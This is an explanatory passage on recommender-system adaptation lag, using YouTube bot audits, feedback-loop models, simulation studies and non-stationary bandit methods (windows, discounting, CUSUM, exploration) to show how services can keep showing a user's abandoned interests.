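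### Sudden events

A miscarriage, a death or the end of a relationship can quickly change what a person wants to see, sometimes within a day. *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* describes one result, nursery advertising after a miscarriage. Another might be a photo service that keeps showing pictures of a former partner because the user has always opened them.

Interviews are a good way to learn what such cases are like. Viewing records may show that someone looked at a picture for a minute, but only she can explain that she was upset and couldn't look away. Interviews can also uncover problems the company didn't think to measure, such as email reminders that arrive after the user has deleted the app.

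Interview studies that recruit people because they have had a problem can't establish how common the problem is. If a researcher advertises for people who have had upsetting recommendations about a former partner and interviews twenty of them, all twenty will have had the experience, whether it happens to half of all users who separate or to one in two thousand. Repeating the study would teach researchers more about the experience, but not how often it occurs.

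To estimate how often a service gets this wrong, researchers have to start with people who went through the event, whatever they were shown afterwards. Way and colleagues used location rather than music to identify people who had moved home, so they could count those whose tastes stayed the same. Tracking pregnancy losses this way would be a serious intrusion. A safer method is a voluntary survey of a random sample of users, in which researchers ask whether they had such an event in the past year and what the service showed them afterwards. If 1% of users had one, a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 100 of them. Some would prefer not to answer, so the estimate would still be uncertain.

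### How quickly YouTube followed a switch

Adaptation lag is hard to measure with real people because nobody knows exactly when their interests changed. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using bots, which are programs that log in to YouTube accounts and play videos from a list. The researchers decide when a bot's apparent interests change, so they know the exact date.

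The researchers began with the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 people in the United States. From these they chose 44 viewing histories with a lot of far-right news, and had the bots play the videos in the same order. Half the bots played 30 videos from such a history, and half played 120. Each bot then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate and mainstream sources. The researchers recorded what YouTube recommended at each step and scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

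They define the "forgetting time" as the number of videos after the switch before the recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer who has never watched far-right videos. To check that the switch caused any change, they compared bots that switched after 30 videos with bots that kept following the far-right history up to video 120. They also repeated each run three times, because YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories.

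YouTube has two main surfaces, meaning places where recommendations appear. The sidebar is the list next to the video that is playing, and the homepage is what a user sees on opening the site. They adapted at different speeds:

| | After 30 videos from the far-right history | After 120 videos from the far-right history |
|---|---|---|
| Sidebar | Neutral on average within about 30 videos; far-right videos gone after 30 to 40 | Adapted at the same rate |
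| Homepage | Neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90 | Adapted more slowly, and was still changing at the end of the 120 moderate videos |

The sidebar may adapt faster because the current video is a good clue about what to show next. If so, a sidebar full of gardening videos wouldn't prove that YouTube had updated its estimate of Ana, since she might just be watching a gardening video. The homepage has no current video to go by, so it is a better test of what YouTube has learned about her.

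The homepage result is also the more worrying one for long-term users. The homepage adapted more slowly after a history of 120 videos than after one of 30, and Ana, who has watched infant-care videos for years, may have seen thousands. Two history lengths aren't enough to estimate how much longer the lag would be for her, but there is little reason to expect it to be as short as it was for the bots.

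The bots also had an easier task than Ana, because after the switch they played moderate videos from a list regardless of what YouTube recommended. Ana mostly chooses from the videos on her page, and if none of them is about gardening, she can only show her new interest by searching. The experiment measures how fast YouTube follows a user who has already changed her behaviour completely, not how long she takes to change it.

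How quickly recommendations disappear can also depend on the topic. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and claimed to have cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. The company may have had reasons to stop recommending some far-right videos quickly that don't apply to videos about teething, so an auditor can't assume that both kinds of recommendation would disappear at the same speed.

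The bots squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days. They played each video for half as long as the real person had, up to a limit of ten minutes. If YouTube gives less weight to older videos, this schedule left the old videos almost no time to lose weight, and a real user might need to watch fewer than 30 new ones for the recommendations to catch up. The researchers doubt that the speed made a meaningful difference but can't rule it out. They ran the bots in early 2023, using histories from desktop computers only. Their result is good evidence about YouTube at that time, but an auditor would need to measure the lag again for today's service or for phones.

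The time it takes to watch thirty videos also varies from person to person. Someone who watches ten a day finishes in three days, while someone who watches three a week needs ten weeks. A company that reports lag only in videos could miss that its occasional users see the wrong page for months.

### Why average engagement hides the lag

A long lag can be hard to see in a company's engagement figures. People who get the wrong recommendations should watch less, but only a small share of users will have changed recently. Suppose a service's users watch 60 minutes a day on average, and 2% of them have had a major change in their lives in the past month. If those users' average drops from 60 minutes to 40 because their recommendations no longer fit, the average for all users falls only to 59.6. A public holiday or a popular new series could easily have a larger effect.

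The average can improve as things get worse. If a quarter of those 20,000 users give up and leave, the average for all remaining users rises from 59.6 minutes to 59.7. Engagement may not fall for someone like Ana, who still lets infant-care videos run while she cooks.

The same arithmetic can lead a company to reject an improvement. Imagine that engineers test a version that adapts faster. It gives the 20,000 recently changed users back 10 of the 20 minutes they had lost, but it makes recommendations slightly less steady for everyone else, who watch 0.3 minutes less. The overall average falls by about 0.1 minutes:

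0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.2 − 0.294 ≈ −0.1

An A/B test judged on average viewing time would favour the slower version. That might be the right decision, since the small loss affects 980,000 people. But the company should know it is making a trade-off, which the average doesn't show.

In the comics experiment, the overall average hid opposite effects in two groups of readers. The office strip's average rating differed by only 0.05 points between the two orders, so anyone looking only at that average would have concluded that order made no difference. But when the series rotated, people who read comics less often than daily rated the strip 0.55 points higher, while daily readers rated it 0.65 points lower. The exact figures are uncertain because Liu and colleagues had only about 40 people per order.

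The remedy is to look separately at people whose lives have recently changed. A company can identify some of them from what they tell it, for instance in a survey, or from a sudden and lasting shift in their searches. It then checks how well the recommendations fit each person a week, a month and three months after the change. Measuring from each person's own date of change lets the company analyze someone whose life changed in March together with someone whose life changed in October.

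The analysis has to include people who leave. Suppose 100 users report a change. The homepage catches up after 10 days for 50 of them and after 40 days for another 20, while the remaining 30 quit before it catches up. The mean lag is about 19 days, but this counts only the 70 users whose page caught up. A company that studies only users who stay active, as Mok and colleagues did for a different purpose, would leave out the people who quit because of the lag. A better measure is the share of all affected users whose recommendations have caught up by a given day, which in this example is 50% after 10 days and 70% after 40.

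### A switch test an auditor can run

An auditor without access to the company's records can measure the lag with scripted accounts, much as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did. A test for a user like Ana could go as follows.

1. **Prepare two topics.** The auditor collects infant-care and gardening videos of similar length and popularity, and sets up a classifier to label every recommendation as infant care, gardening or something else. The classifier and its threshold have to stay the same throughout.
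2. **Set up three accounts.** The *switcher* watches 120 infant-care videos and then 120 gardening videos. The *stayer* watches 240 infant-care videos. The *newcomer* watches 240 gardening videos and has never watched anything about babies. The accounts should have the same location, language and stated age, and should play their videos on the same days.
3. **Record each surface separately.** Before each video, a program saves the top items on the homepage, in the sidebar and in any other place the service makes recommendations, such as notifications and emails. It plays the next video from its list regardless of what it finds there.
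4. **Calculate the lag.** For each surface, the auditor subtracts the newcomer's share of infant-care recommendations from the switcher's. The lag is the number of gardening videos after which this gap falls below a limit chosen in advance, say 5 percentage points, and stays there for the next ten videos.
5. **Repeat the test.** The auditor runs it several times with new accounts, because recommendations vary by chance, and also in the opposite direction, from gardening to infant care. If the service drops gardening much faster than it drops babies, the topic itself is affecting the lag.

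The newcomer is necessary because a normal page may still include some of the old topic. If 4% of the recommendations to any gardener are about babies, the switcher's share will never fall to zero, and it doesn't need to. The stayer is necessary because the service may change during the test. If infant-care videos became rarer for everyone in the same week, perhaps because the company had updated its algorithm, they would become rarer on the stayer's page too.

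Here is how the results might look, with invented figures for the share of recommendations about infant care:

| Videos since the switch | Homepage: stayer | Homepage: switcher | Homepage: newcomer | Sidebar: switcher | Sidebar: newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 4% | 80% | 3% |
| 30 | 71% | 40% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 60 | 69% | 22% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 120 | 70% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

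The sidebar's gap has fallen to 3 points by the thirtieth video, so its lag is at most 30 videos if the gap stays that small. The homepage still has a gap of 8 points after 120 videos. The auditor should report its lag as "more than 120 videos", not 120, since nobody knows when it would have caught up. Averaging the two surfaces would hide the longer lag on the homepage, which is the page Ana sees first.

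At least some accounts should run at a realistic speed, such as three videos a day, at which the part after the switch takes forty days. If these accounts need fewer videos than accounts that finish in two days, the service is probably giving less weight to old viewing as time passes. The auditor could also add accounts that choose from the recommendations instead of following a list, for example by playing the first gardening video on the homepage, or an infant-care video if there isn't one. These accounts should keep getting the old topic for longer, and the difference would show how much of the delay comes from having to choose from an outdated page. Accounts that press "not interested" on infant-care videos would test whether the service's controls shorten the lag.

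The last step is to check for relapse. Once the switcher's page has caught up, both the switcher and the newcomer play a single teething video and then go back to gardening. Any account that has just watched a baby video will normally be shown more of them, so the newcomer's page serves as the baseline. If infant care rises to 9% of the newcomer's homepage but to 30% of the switcher's, the extra 21 percentage points come from the old history. The auditor then counts how many gardening videos it takes for the difference to disappear.

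In a related study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked at people who watched up to six far-right videos in quick succession, and found that the recommender didn't respond by pushing more of them. This is mildly reassuring, but those people hadn't given up the topic beforehand, so we can't tell from this what happens when someone returns just once to an interest they had dropped.

A strong relapse means that the service had kept the old interest and only ranked it lower. This is useful for someone who returns to a hobby every winter. But if Ana opens a teething video to send to a friend, the service could show her a page of baby videos again. If she then watches some of them because there is little else to choose from, the lag could become permanent.

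## How feedback loops keep old interests in place

A lag can become permanent because of the feedback loop, the cycle in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour becomes the data for later recommendations. For Ana, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The service predicts what she will click from what she did with the videos it showed her before.
2. It fills her page with the topic that has done best so far, infant care.
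3. She clicks some of those videos and ignores others, and the service records both. It learns nothing about gardening, because there was no gardening video for her to click or ignore.
4. It retrains on the new records, nearly all of them about infant care, and starts again.

The service therefore keeps collecting evidence about her old interest and almost none about her new one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) call this kind of feedback "self-censoring". If changing the recommendations has a downside, or happens only when the evidence passes some threshold, the few signals about a neglected topic may never be enough to trigger a change. Luo, Yao and Zhang call this range of weak evidence the "inaction zone".

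### How long old clicks can outweigh new ones

Suppose Ana's service always shows her the topic with the highest lifetime average, meaning her clicks on the topic divided by the number of times she has been shown it. Infant care has 500 clicks in 1,000 showings, an average of 0.50. Gardening has 30 clicks in 100 showings, or 0.30. Both averages were accurate when she had a baby. Today she would click 20% of infant-care videos and 60% of gardening videos, but the service still shows her infant care.

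| Further infant-care showings | Total clicks | Total showings | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 600 | 1,500 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,000 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

The averages meet after 2,000 more infant-care videos, which takes 100 days at 20 videos a day. Ana clicks 400 of them, while she would have clicked about 1,200 gardening videos in the same period. The reward passes the perfect-prediction test here, so changing it wouldn't help.

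Even then, the switch depends on luck. If Ana clicks the first gardening video, gardening's average rises to 0.307 and the service shows her another. If she skips it, the average drops to 0.297, and the service shows her about 90 more infant-care videos before it tries gardening again.

The general formula for the wait is

n = N(a − g)/(g − r)

where N is the number of past showings of the old topic, a its lifetime average, g the recorded average of the new topic and r the user's present click rate on the old one. Ana's present interest in gardening, 0.60, doesn't appear in it. The wait would be just as long if she were ready to click every gardening video in the catalogue, because the switch happens only when infant care has done badly enough. The wait also grows in proportion to N. With 5,000 past showings instead of 1,000, it would be 10,000 videos, which is in keeping with the slower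 adaptation of YouTube's homepage after the bots' longer histories.

Now suppose that Ana's click rate on infant care had fallen only to 0.35. Her lifetime average would fall towards 0.35 but never reach 0.30, so the service would never show her gardening again. She would click 35 videos in every hundred when she could have been clicking 60. The wait of 2,000 videos is a long adaptation lag, but this mismatch is permanent. An auditor would find it hard to tell the two apart in the early weeks. After 500 more videos, the average is 0.40 in the case of the lag and 0.45 in the case of the permanent mismatch, and both are still falling.

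A real service can use more than two averages. It can learn from other users, discount old clicks or test a few uncertain items, and any of these can shorten the wait. But the arithmetic shows that the loop can persist even after Ana's interests have changed.

### When exposure strengthens the interest

The videos might also affect what Ana wants. She may grow fond of a presenter, or get halfway through a series on toddler sleep and want to finish it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes an "echo chamber", in which repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest, from a "filter bubble", in which the system selects limited content.

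Even a slight strengthening of Ana's old interest can turn the lag into a permanent mismatch. If her click rate for infant care again starts at 0.20, but every hundred showings raise it by half a percentage point, her lifetime average bottoms out at about 0.33 and then climbs, so it never falls to gardening's 0.30.

An auditor with access to the service can test for the two effects separately. To check the estimate, the auditor shows gardening videos to a random sample of people like Ana. If they click on 60% of the videos from the start, the recorded 0.30 was wrong. To check for strengthening, the auditor removes infant care from the pages of a random half of these users for a month, then shows both halves the same infant-care videos. A lower click rate among those who had the break would suggest that exposure had been sustaining the interest. The break could also raise the click rate, since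 people who were tired of a topic may come back to it refreshed.

Newer evidence solves only the first problem. If exposure has renewed Ana's interest in babies, the newer evidence will include her clicks on baby-related content, but someone still has to decide whether the service should be building up that interest.

### Interest that runs to an extreme

Jiang and colleagues model a user's interest as a dynamical system, in which its next value depends on its present one. Interest in item a at step t is a number μₜ(a), which is high if the user likes the item and negative if she doesn't. At each step the recommender shows some items, the user reacts, and her reaction can change both her interest and the recommender's estimate of it.

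The simplest version has one item that the system shows over and over:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Suppose b = 0 and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, each showing adds a tenth to the interest, which reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, because the user tires of the item a little each time, interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings and almost to zero after fifty. Any k between −2 and 0 eventually brings interest to a stable level. With a positive k, interest moves away from the balance point without limit, unless it starts exactly there.

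The paper calls interests degenerate when their distance from where they started grows without limit. Under weak degeneracy the distance passes every bound at some time but may shrink again in between, while under strong degeneracy it grows and doesn't come back. Two theorems give sufficient conditions for a user whose reactions are partly random and who sees the item for ever:

- **Weak degeneracy** follows if there is some level of interest above which a showing always has some chance of raising it, and below which a showing always has some chance of lowering it.
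- **Strong degeneracy** follows if, in addition, no single showing moves interest by more than a fixed amount, very high interest rises on average by at least some minimum per showing, and very low interest falls in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild. Even an interest that moves up or down at random, like a coin toss, meets the condition for weak degeneracy, so weak degeneracy needn't mean that the recommender has reinforced anything. The condition for strong degeneracy is more demanding. It requires that someone who is already very interested becomes still more interested with each showing, on average and indefinitely, which isn't true of anyone who eventually gets bored.

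To compare algorithms, the researchers simulated a system that showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click was 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ was the user's interest in the item, so an interest of 0 meant a 50% chance and an interest of 3 about 95%. Each item had its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. When the user clicked on an item, the simulation added its step size to the user's interest in it. When the user saw an item but didn't click, the simulation subtracted the step size.

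| System | How it chose the five items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The items with the largest step size, whose interest was easiest to build up | Fastest |
| Oracle | The items with the highest current interest, which it knew exactly | Second |
| Thompson sampling | It drew a plausible click rate for each item from past clicks and took the highest draws | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Items it had never shown came first, then those with the best click average plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth |
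| Random | At random | Slowest |

With every system except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. The Oracle's exact knowledge of the user would end Ana's 2,000-video wait at once, but in this simulation it produced faster drift than learning from clicks, because the Oracle always knows the user's favourites and keeps showing them. The Optimal Oracle collects the most clicks in the long run because it picks the interests that grow, which is a simple case of an influence incentive.

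Small random errors in the Oracle's choices sped up the drift because they let it find, by chance, items whose interest grew faster. Larger errors slowed the drift again. With a fixed list, the system has to keep repeating some item endlessly, but with new items it can limit how often it repeats any of them. When the list kept growing, drift stopped under the random system and nearly stopped under upper confidence bound, even if the growth slowed over time. Thompson sampling needed new items at a constant rate, and drift continued under the two oracles regardless. This may not help Ana, because an "item" in the model can be a whole category, and new videos about babies still repeat the topic of infant care.

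In the simulation, the step size is negative for about half the items, so a click lowers interest and a skip raises it, which pulls interest back towards the middle. These items don't meet the conditions of the paper's theorem on strong degeneracy, which weakens the claim that interest in every item runs to an extreme under that theorem. The narrowing to five items doesn't depend on the items with negative step sizes.

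### Noise, lost interests and users who push back

Real people click by accident and skip things they like. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, studied whether such behavior breaks the loop. They added random noise to the simulated user's interest before each decision, with no bias up or down. Stronger noise slowed the growth of interest but didn't stop it, either in theory or in simulations with four algorithms. Similarly, an occasional random click on a gardening video won't break Ana's loop if random clicks on baby videos are just as common.

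Losing interest altogether does limit the loop. In their second model, each step has a probability q of a restart, which moves the interest back towards its starting value and leaves only a share s of what had built up. If d is the average change per step, the expected interest stays below

d × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1)

In the simulations, d was 0.005. If complete restarts (s = 0) happen once every hundred steps on average, the ceiling is about 0.5, which gives a click chance of 62%. If they happen once every thousand steps, the ceiling is about 5 and the click chance is more than 99%.

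So restarts have to be frequent to matter. They may well be frequent for passing crazes, but a change like a child starting school is much rarer. If Ana goes through 20 steps a day and has one such change every five years, q is 1 in 36,500 and the ceiling is about 180, which is too high to matter in practice. The restart also changes only her interest, and the system still has to detect the change. Khritankov and Pilkevich didn't test algorithms designed for users who change, but they suggest these might suit sudden changes particularly well.

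Users can also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model someone who notices that the content is changing her and clicks less. Her opinion x lies between −1 and 1, and so does the recommended content u. After a click, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion x₀, her present opinion and the content:

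x_next = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

If she doesn't click, only the original and present opinions count, so she drifts back to where she began. In their main experiment α is 0.25, β is 0.2, the user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends +1. They compare three policies:

- A user who always clicks ends up at 0.375, on the other side of the scale from where she started.
- A user who halves her clicks in each block of eight recommendations soon stops clicking and returns to −1, but she gets nothing more from the service.
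- A user who cuts back by three clicks per block, and only while she is more than 0.1 from her original opinion, settles at two clicks in every eight. Within a block she drifts further than 0.1, but she is back within that distance by the end.

The last policy gave the user the best result of the three in that experiment, though a user who cares more about the content than about her opinion may do just as well by always clicking. The favorable result depends on how fast people recover. With these settings, skipping one recommendation moves the always-clicking user from 0.375 to −0.39, and skipping two more moves her to −0.88. Nobody measured that recovery in real users, and the main analysis uses a platform that repeats the same recommendation whatever she does.

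The model also assumes that x₀ never changes and is worth protecting. If x₀ is Ana's interest in gardening today, cutting back on baby videos preserves it. But if the model had started when her child was born, x₀ would be infant care, and gardening would count as drift.

### What the simulations build in

Much of the vocabulary in this line of work comes from *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). The researchers studied what happens when a system trains on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced, but treats that behaviour as freely chosen. They call this algorithmic confounding. Their 100 simulated users had fixed preferences and chose one item per step, based on a good but imperfect idea of what they would like and on each item's place in the list.

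When the system trained only once, similar users briefly consumed more of the same items, then returned to the level of overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced. When it retrained at every step, their behaviour kept converging without a matching gain in the value they got from it. Users who got less value generally converged more. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper about a simulation tool of that name, rebuilt the experiment from the published description, ran it 400 times per algorithm and found qualitatively similar results.

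Because preferences were fixed, only the system's choices and estimates could have caused the convergence. But Chaney and colleagues measured how similar different users became, which doesn't show whether recommendations keep up with changes in one user's life. Ana could be stuck with baby videos even on a service whose users were all growing less alike.

They also warn that tests on past data favour algorithms similar to the one that produced the data, and this applies to Ana more directly. Suppose engineers compare two rankers by how well each predicts last month's clicks. Ana's clicks came from a page of infant-care videos, so a ranker that favours infant care will score well, and one that correctly predicts her interest in gardening will not score any higher for it.

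In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) object that earlier simulations often relied on star ratings, skipped retraining or tested only a few algorithms. They started from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners, then simulated two years of use with eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. They also varied how often the simulated users followed a recommendation, from never to always.

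At the end of the two years, listeners who followed recommendations more often had spread their plays more evenly, and for shoppers the effect was mild. Over time, though, individual diversity fell at every setting. The researchers attribute this to the feedback loop, but diversity also fell when users never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused it in that case. A likelier cause is the simulation's rule for independent choices, which built in habit by drawing 40% of the options from things the person had already consumed most.

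None of these simulated users is quite like Ana, whose interests changed because of something outside the service. Chaney's users never change, Jiang's change only in response to what they see, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's return to where they started. The restarts in Khritankov and Pilkevich's model come closest to her situation. The simulations show that a loop can hold an old interest in place under their stated assumptions. Finding out how often this happens, and for how long, requires data from real services.

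### What happens on real platforms

The most direct field evidence comes, by accident, from a campaign to get people to go to bed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos reminding viewers that it was late. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

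Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the platform had stopped promoting the videos. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in people's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the other group's, a rise from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The share of parenting and family videos was 0.5% lower.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and that their reactions to a single one moved the system out of its inaction zone. The topics that gained the most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign, which supports this conclusion. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in the following weeks, much less than games, anime or sport, which fits less well. People who stay up later may also watch different things at that hour, and a late-night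 habit could last for weeks without the algorithm reinforcing it. The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in what people see can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence about how much of the effect came from a corrected estimate.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users' data, found little change in later recommendations after someone liked or shared a video. This is compatible with the result above, because a reaction to something the system rarely shows can carry far more information than another like for a familiar topic. One more click on infant care would raise Ana's lifetime average for that topic from 0.5000 to 0.5005, while one click on gardening would raise her average for gardening from 0.300 to 0.307, about fourteen times as much.

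Evidence also suggests that people do much of the narrowing themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which separated the effects of users' choices from those of the algorithm's ranking and found that the choices contributed more to political echo chambers. Barlacchi and colleagues list field studies with conflicting results, some in which recommendations increased the variety of what individuals consumed and others in which they reduced it.

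The Facebook finding suggests that the algorithm may not be responsible for every baby video Ana watches, since she may still be choosing some of them. But the finding doesn't rule out the algorithm's influence, because her choices depend on what the feed contains. Findings about political news in 2015 may also not apply to hobbies on a video service today.

Users can also break the loop by finding videos on their own. Suppose Ana searches for gardening videos, and the service counts each one she opens as a showing and a click. After she opens 40, gardening has 70 clicks in 140 showings, an average of 0.50. That matches infant care before the service has shown her any of the 2,000 extra videos. The same 40 would also end the mismatch that was otherwise permanent. If the service excludes searches from the data behind her home page, they won't affect what it recommends there, so an auditor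 should find out which behaviour the service counts before concluding that a user is stuck.

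## Forgetting old data and testing new interests

Ana shouldn't have to search for 40 gardening videos before her recommendations reflect her new interest. The service can give her old clicks less weight, or show her some gardening videos and see how she responds. Both methods correct the user estimate but don't change the reward, so they only help if the reward passes the perfect-prediction test.

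### Three ways to forget

A sliding window averages only the most recent showings. Suppose the service keeps the last 200 showings of each topic. Ana's click rate for infant care has dropped from 0.50 to 0.20, and the service still estimates gardening at 0.30. After n more infant-care videos, the window holds n new showings and 200 − n old ones:

windowed average = 0.50 − 0.30 × n/200

This falls below 0.30 after 134 showings, which takes Ana about a week, compared with 100 days for the lifetime average. The length of her earlier history no longer matters, so it would still take 134 showings if she had 5,000 past showings instead of 1,000.

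Exponential discounting keeps every showing but shrinks its weight as it ages:

discounted average = Σ γ^age × click / Σ γ^age

Here "click" is 1 or 0, and "age" is the number of showings of that topic since. This γ discounts past showings, unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which applies to future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a showing of age 100 counts 37% as much as a new one. Infant care's average becomes 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.99ⁿ after n showings, so it falls below 0.30 after 110.

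Both methods make the estimate noisier, so the service makes more ranking mistakes even if Ana's interests never change. Suppose she consistently clicks 50% of infant-sleep videos and 45% of toddler-meal videos. The service ranks the two topics in the wrong order a little over 1% of the time with 1,000 showings of each, and about 16% of the time with 200 of each. A discount of 0.99 is as noisy as a window of 200 showings.

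The discount can be slower than the window because it never fully discards the old data. If Ana's click rate for infant care had fallen only to 0.28, the window would need 182 showings and the discount 239.

The third method is change detection, which keeps the whole history until a test finds that something has changed. A standard test from industrial quality control, called CUSUM, keeps a running total:

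new total = max(0, old total + 0.35 − click)

The 0.35 is halfway between Ana's old rate and the lower rate that the service is meant to detect. While she clicks half the videos, the total tends to fall back to zero. Once she clicks only a fifth, it rises by 0.15 per showing on average. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 5, the service detects the change after about 30 showings. It can then discard the data from before the total was last at zero.

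| Method | Showings until gardening overtakes | Cost if Ana hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average | 2,000 | Standard error of 0.016 |
| Window of 200 | 134 | Standard error of 0.035 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 110 | Standard error of 0.035 |
| CUSUM | About 30 | A false alarm roughly every 5,000 showings, which throws away good data |

CUSUM looks best here partly because it is set to detect the same drop that occurs in the example. If Ana's rate had fallen only to 0.35, the total would have no upward trend, and the alarm would take several times as long.

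### How long the window should be

The right amount of forgetting depends on how often a person changes. Researchers study this with the multi-armed bandit, a model named after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines ("arms") without knowing how well each one pays. For Ana's service, the arms are topics and a payout is a click. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed the case in which payouts stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown moments. With a window of τ showings, they prove that the expected number of times the system picks a given arm when it isn't the best is at most

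C × T log τ / τ + τ × Υ + (log τ)²

where T is the total number of showings, Υ the number of jumps, and C depends mainly on how far apart the arms are. The first term is the price of a short memory, and the second is the price of a long one, since each jump can mislead the system for up to τ showings. If there are no jumps, the best window is the whole history.

If the service doesn't know how far apart the topics are, the paper suggests a window of about 2√(T log T/Υ) for rewards between 0 and 1. Ana sees about 36,500 videos in five years. The formula gives a window of about 1,240 showings, or two months, if she changes once, and about 280, or two weeks, if she changes twenty times. A window of 200 would suit someone who changes about 38 times in five years. These windows count showings of all topics together, so they can't be compared directly with the per-topic window above.

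In one of the paper's simulations, an option's chance of giving a reward rose from 40% to 90% at step 3,000, then fell back to 40% at step 5,000. A standard algorithm with no forgetting detected the improvement quickly, but took very long to return to the best of the other options after the drop. It had collected a lot of favourable evidence during the good period, much as Ana's service did when she had a baby.

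### Why the service also has to explore

Forgetting doesn't reliably help when the mismatch is permanent. If Ana still clicks 35% of infant-care videos, a window or a discount brings her infant-care average down to 0.35, which is correct and still above gardening's recorded 0.30. Halving the weight of all 100 old gardening showings doesn't help either, because it leaves the equivalent of 15 clicks in 50 showings, which is still 0.30. A change detector can't pick up a new interest in a topic that the service never shows.

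Noise in a window of 200 showings would put Ana's infant-care average below 0.30 about 6% of the time, and the service would then try a gardening video. That might help her, but the benefit would come from the trial, so the service might as well schedule one.

Suppose the service has infant care correctly at 0.35, and Ana would click 60% of gardening videos. After m trial showings, gardening's average is

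(30 + 0.60m) / (100 + m)

This passes 0.35 at the 21st trial. If the service uses 5% of its showings for gardening trials, which is one video a day for Ana, reaching that trial takes about 420 showings in all, or three weeks.

Exploration works better with forgetting. A lifetime average for infant care would still be far above 0.35 after three weeks, and gardening would need about 1,290 showings in all to overtake it. With a window of 200, the infant-care average reflects the user's current interest well before the 420 showings are over.

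This exploration loses few clicks. If Ana hadn't changed and still clicked 50% of infant-care videos and 30% of gardening videos, one trial a day would lose one click every five days, or 2% of her clicks. Choosing what to try is harder. If the service divided the same 5% equally among twenty possible new interests, it would have to show Ana 8,400 videos in all before it had tested gardening enough, which would take more than a year. The service should therefore start with topics that Ana has searched for, or that people with similar histories have taken up.

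The upper confidence bound algorithm can schedule such trials itself, through its bonus for rarely shown topics. In Garivier and Moulines's version, the bonus comes on top of the topic's windowed average:

bonus = √(ξ log τ / N)

N is the number of times the topic appears in the window, which covers the last τ showings of any topic, and ξ is a constant, 1/2 in their simulations. If the service stops showing gardening, the gardening showings drop out of the window, N falls and the bonus grows until the service tries gardening again. This would end Ana's permanent mismatch. But if her interests hadn't changed, a window of 200 would still use about 25 of every 200 showings on gardening, and she would lose 5 clicks in every 100.

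Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Garivier and Moulines prove that, under mild conditions, a policy's expected loss when something changes is at least a constant times T/L, where T is the number of rounds and L is the policy's expected loss when nothing changes. A service that has almost stopped exploring because its users seem stable will be very slow to detect a change in one of them.

### What frequent change costs

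Garivier and Moulines count the number of changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead, so their theory covers gradual drift as well as sudden jumps. They add up, over all steps, the largest change in any arm's expected reward:

Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V

V is the variation budget. If Ana's click rate for infant care falls by 0.30 and her rate for gardening rises by 0.30 at the same moment, the two changes together use 0.30 of the budget. If they happen at different times, they use 0.60.

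The paper measures a policy by its regret, meaning the expected reward it loses compared with an oracle that always picks the best arm at that moment. With K arms, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee is of the order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

up to a factor that is logarithmic in K. When rewards never change, the corresponding figure grows only with √T.

The two-thirds power comes from a worst-case user whose T recommendations fall into blocks of length L. In each block, one randomly chosen topic is better than the others by ε. If ε is about 1/√L, the clicks in one block are too noisy to show which topic it is, so the service loses about √L clicks per block, or T/√L in total. Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but each new block uses ε of the variation budget V. The shortest blocks the budget allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) long, which makes the total loss about V^(1/3)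 × T^(2/3).

If a user stays eight times as long but her total change, V, is the same, the worst-case loss grows only fourfold, so the loss per recommendation halves. But if she keeps changing at the same rate, V grows in proportion to T, and the worst-case loss per recommendation doesn't shrink however long she stays.

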